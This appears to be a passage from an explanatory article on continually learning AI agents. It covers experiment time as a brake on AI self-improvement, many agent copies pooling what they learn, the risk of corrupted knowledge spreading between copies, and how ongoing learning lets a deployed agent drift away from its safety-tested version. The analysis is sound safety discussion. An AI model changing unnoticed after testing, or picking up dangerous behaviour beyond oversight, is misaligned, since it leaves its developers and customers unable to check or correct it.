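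Finally, they argue that real experiments take time, which naturally limits how fast AI can improve itself. Reed and the DeepMind researchers describe the same delay, and Reed considers it great news. The delay would give people time to notice problems while AI was still spreading through the economy.

The brake would be weakest in AI research, though, because experiments there run at the speed of computers. And although it limits how quickly one experiment can finish, many can run at once. A million copies of an agent could each work in a different business and every night share what they had learned. Patel has called a version of this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion. Sutton also expects copies to share knowledge, but he warned in his interview with Patel that you could "lose your mind this way", because what an agent takes in from another copy might be corrupt and change the agent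 in ways it didn't intend.

Constant learning also makes safety testing harder. A company can spend months examining a fixed model before releasing it, and customers will then use the same model it examined. The kind of agent Oak Lab wants to build would start to differ from the tested version on its first day of use. If the agent learned something dangerous in a customer's office, the company would find out only if it kept testing the agent there.
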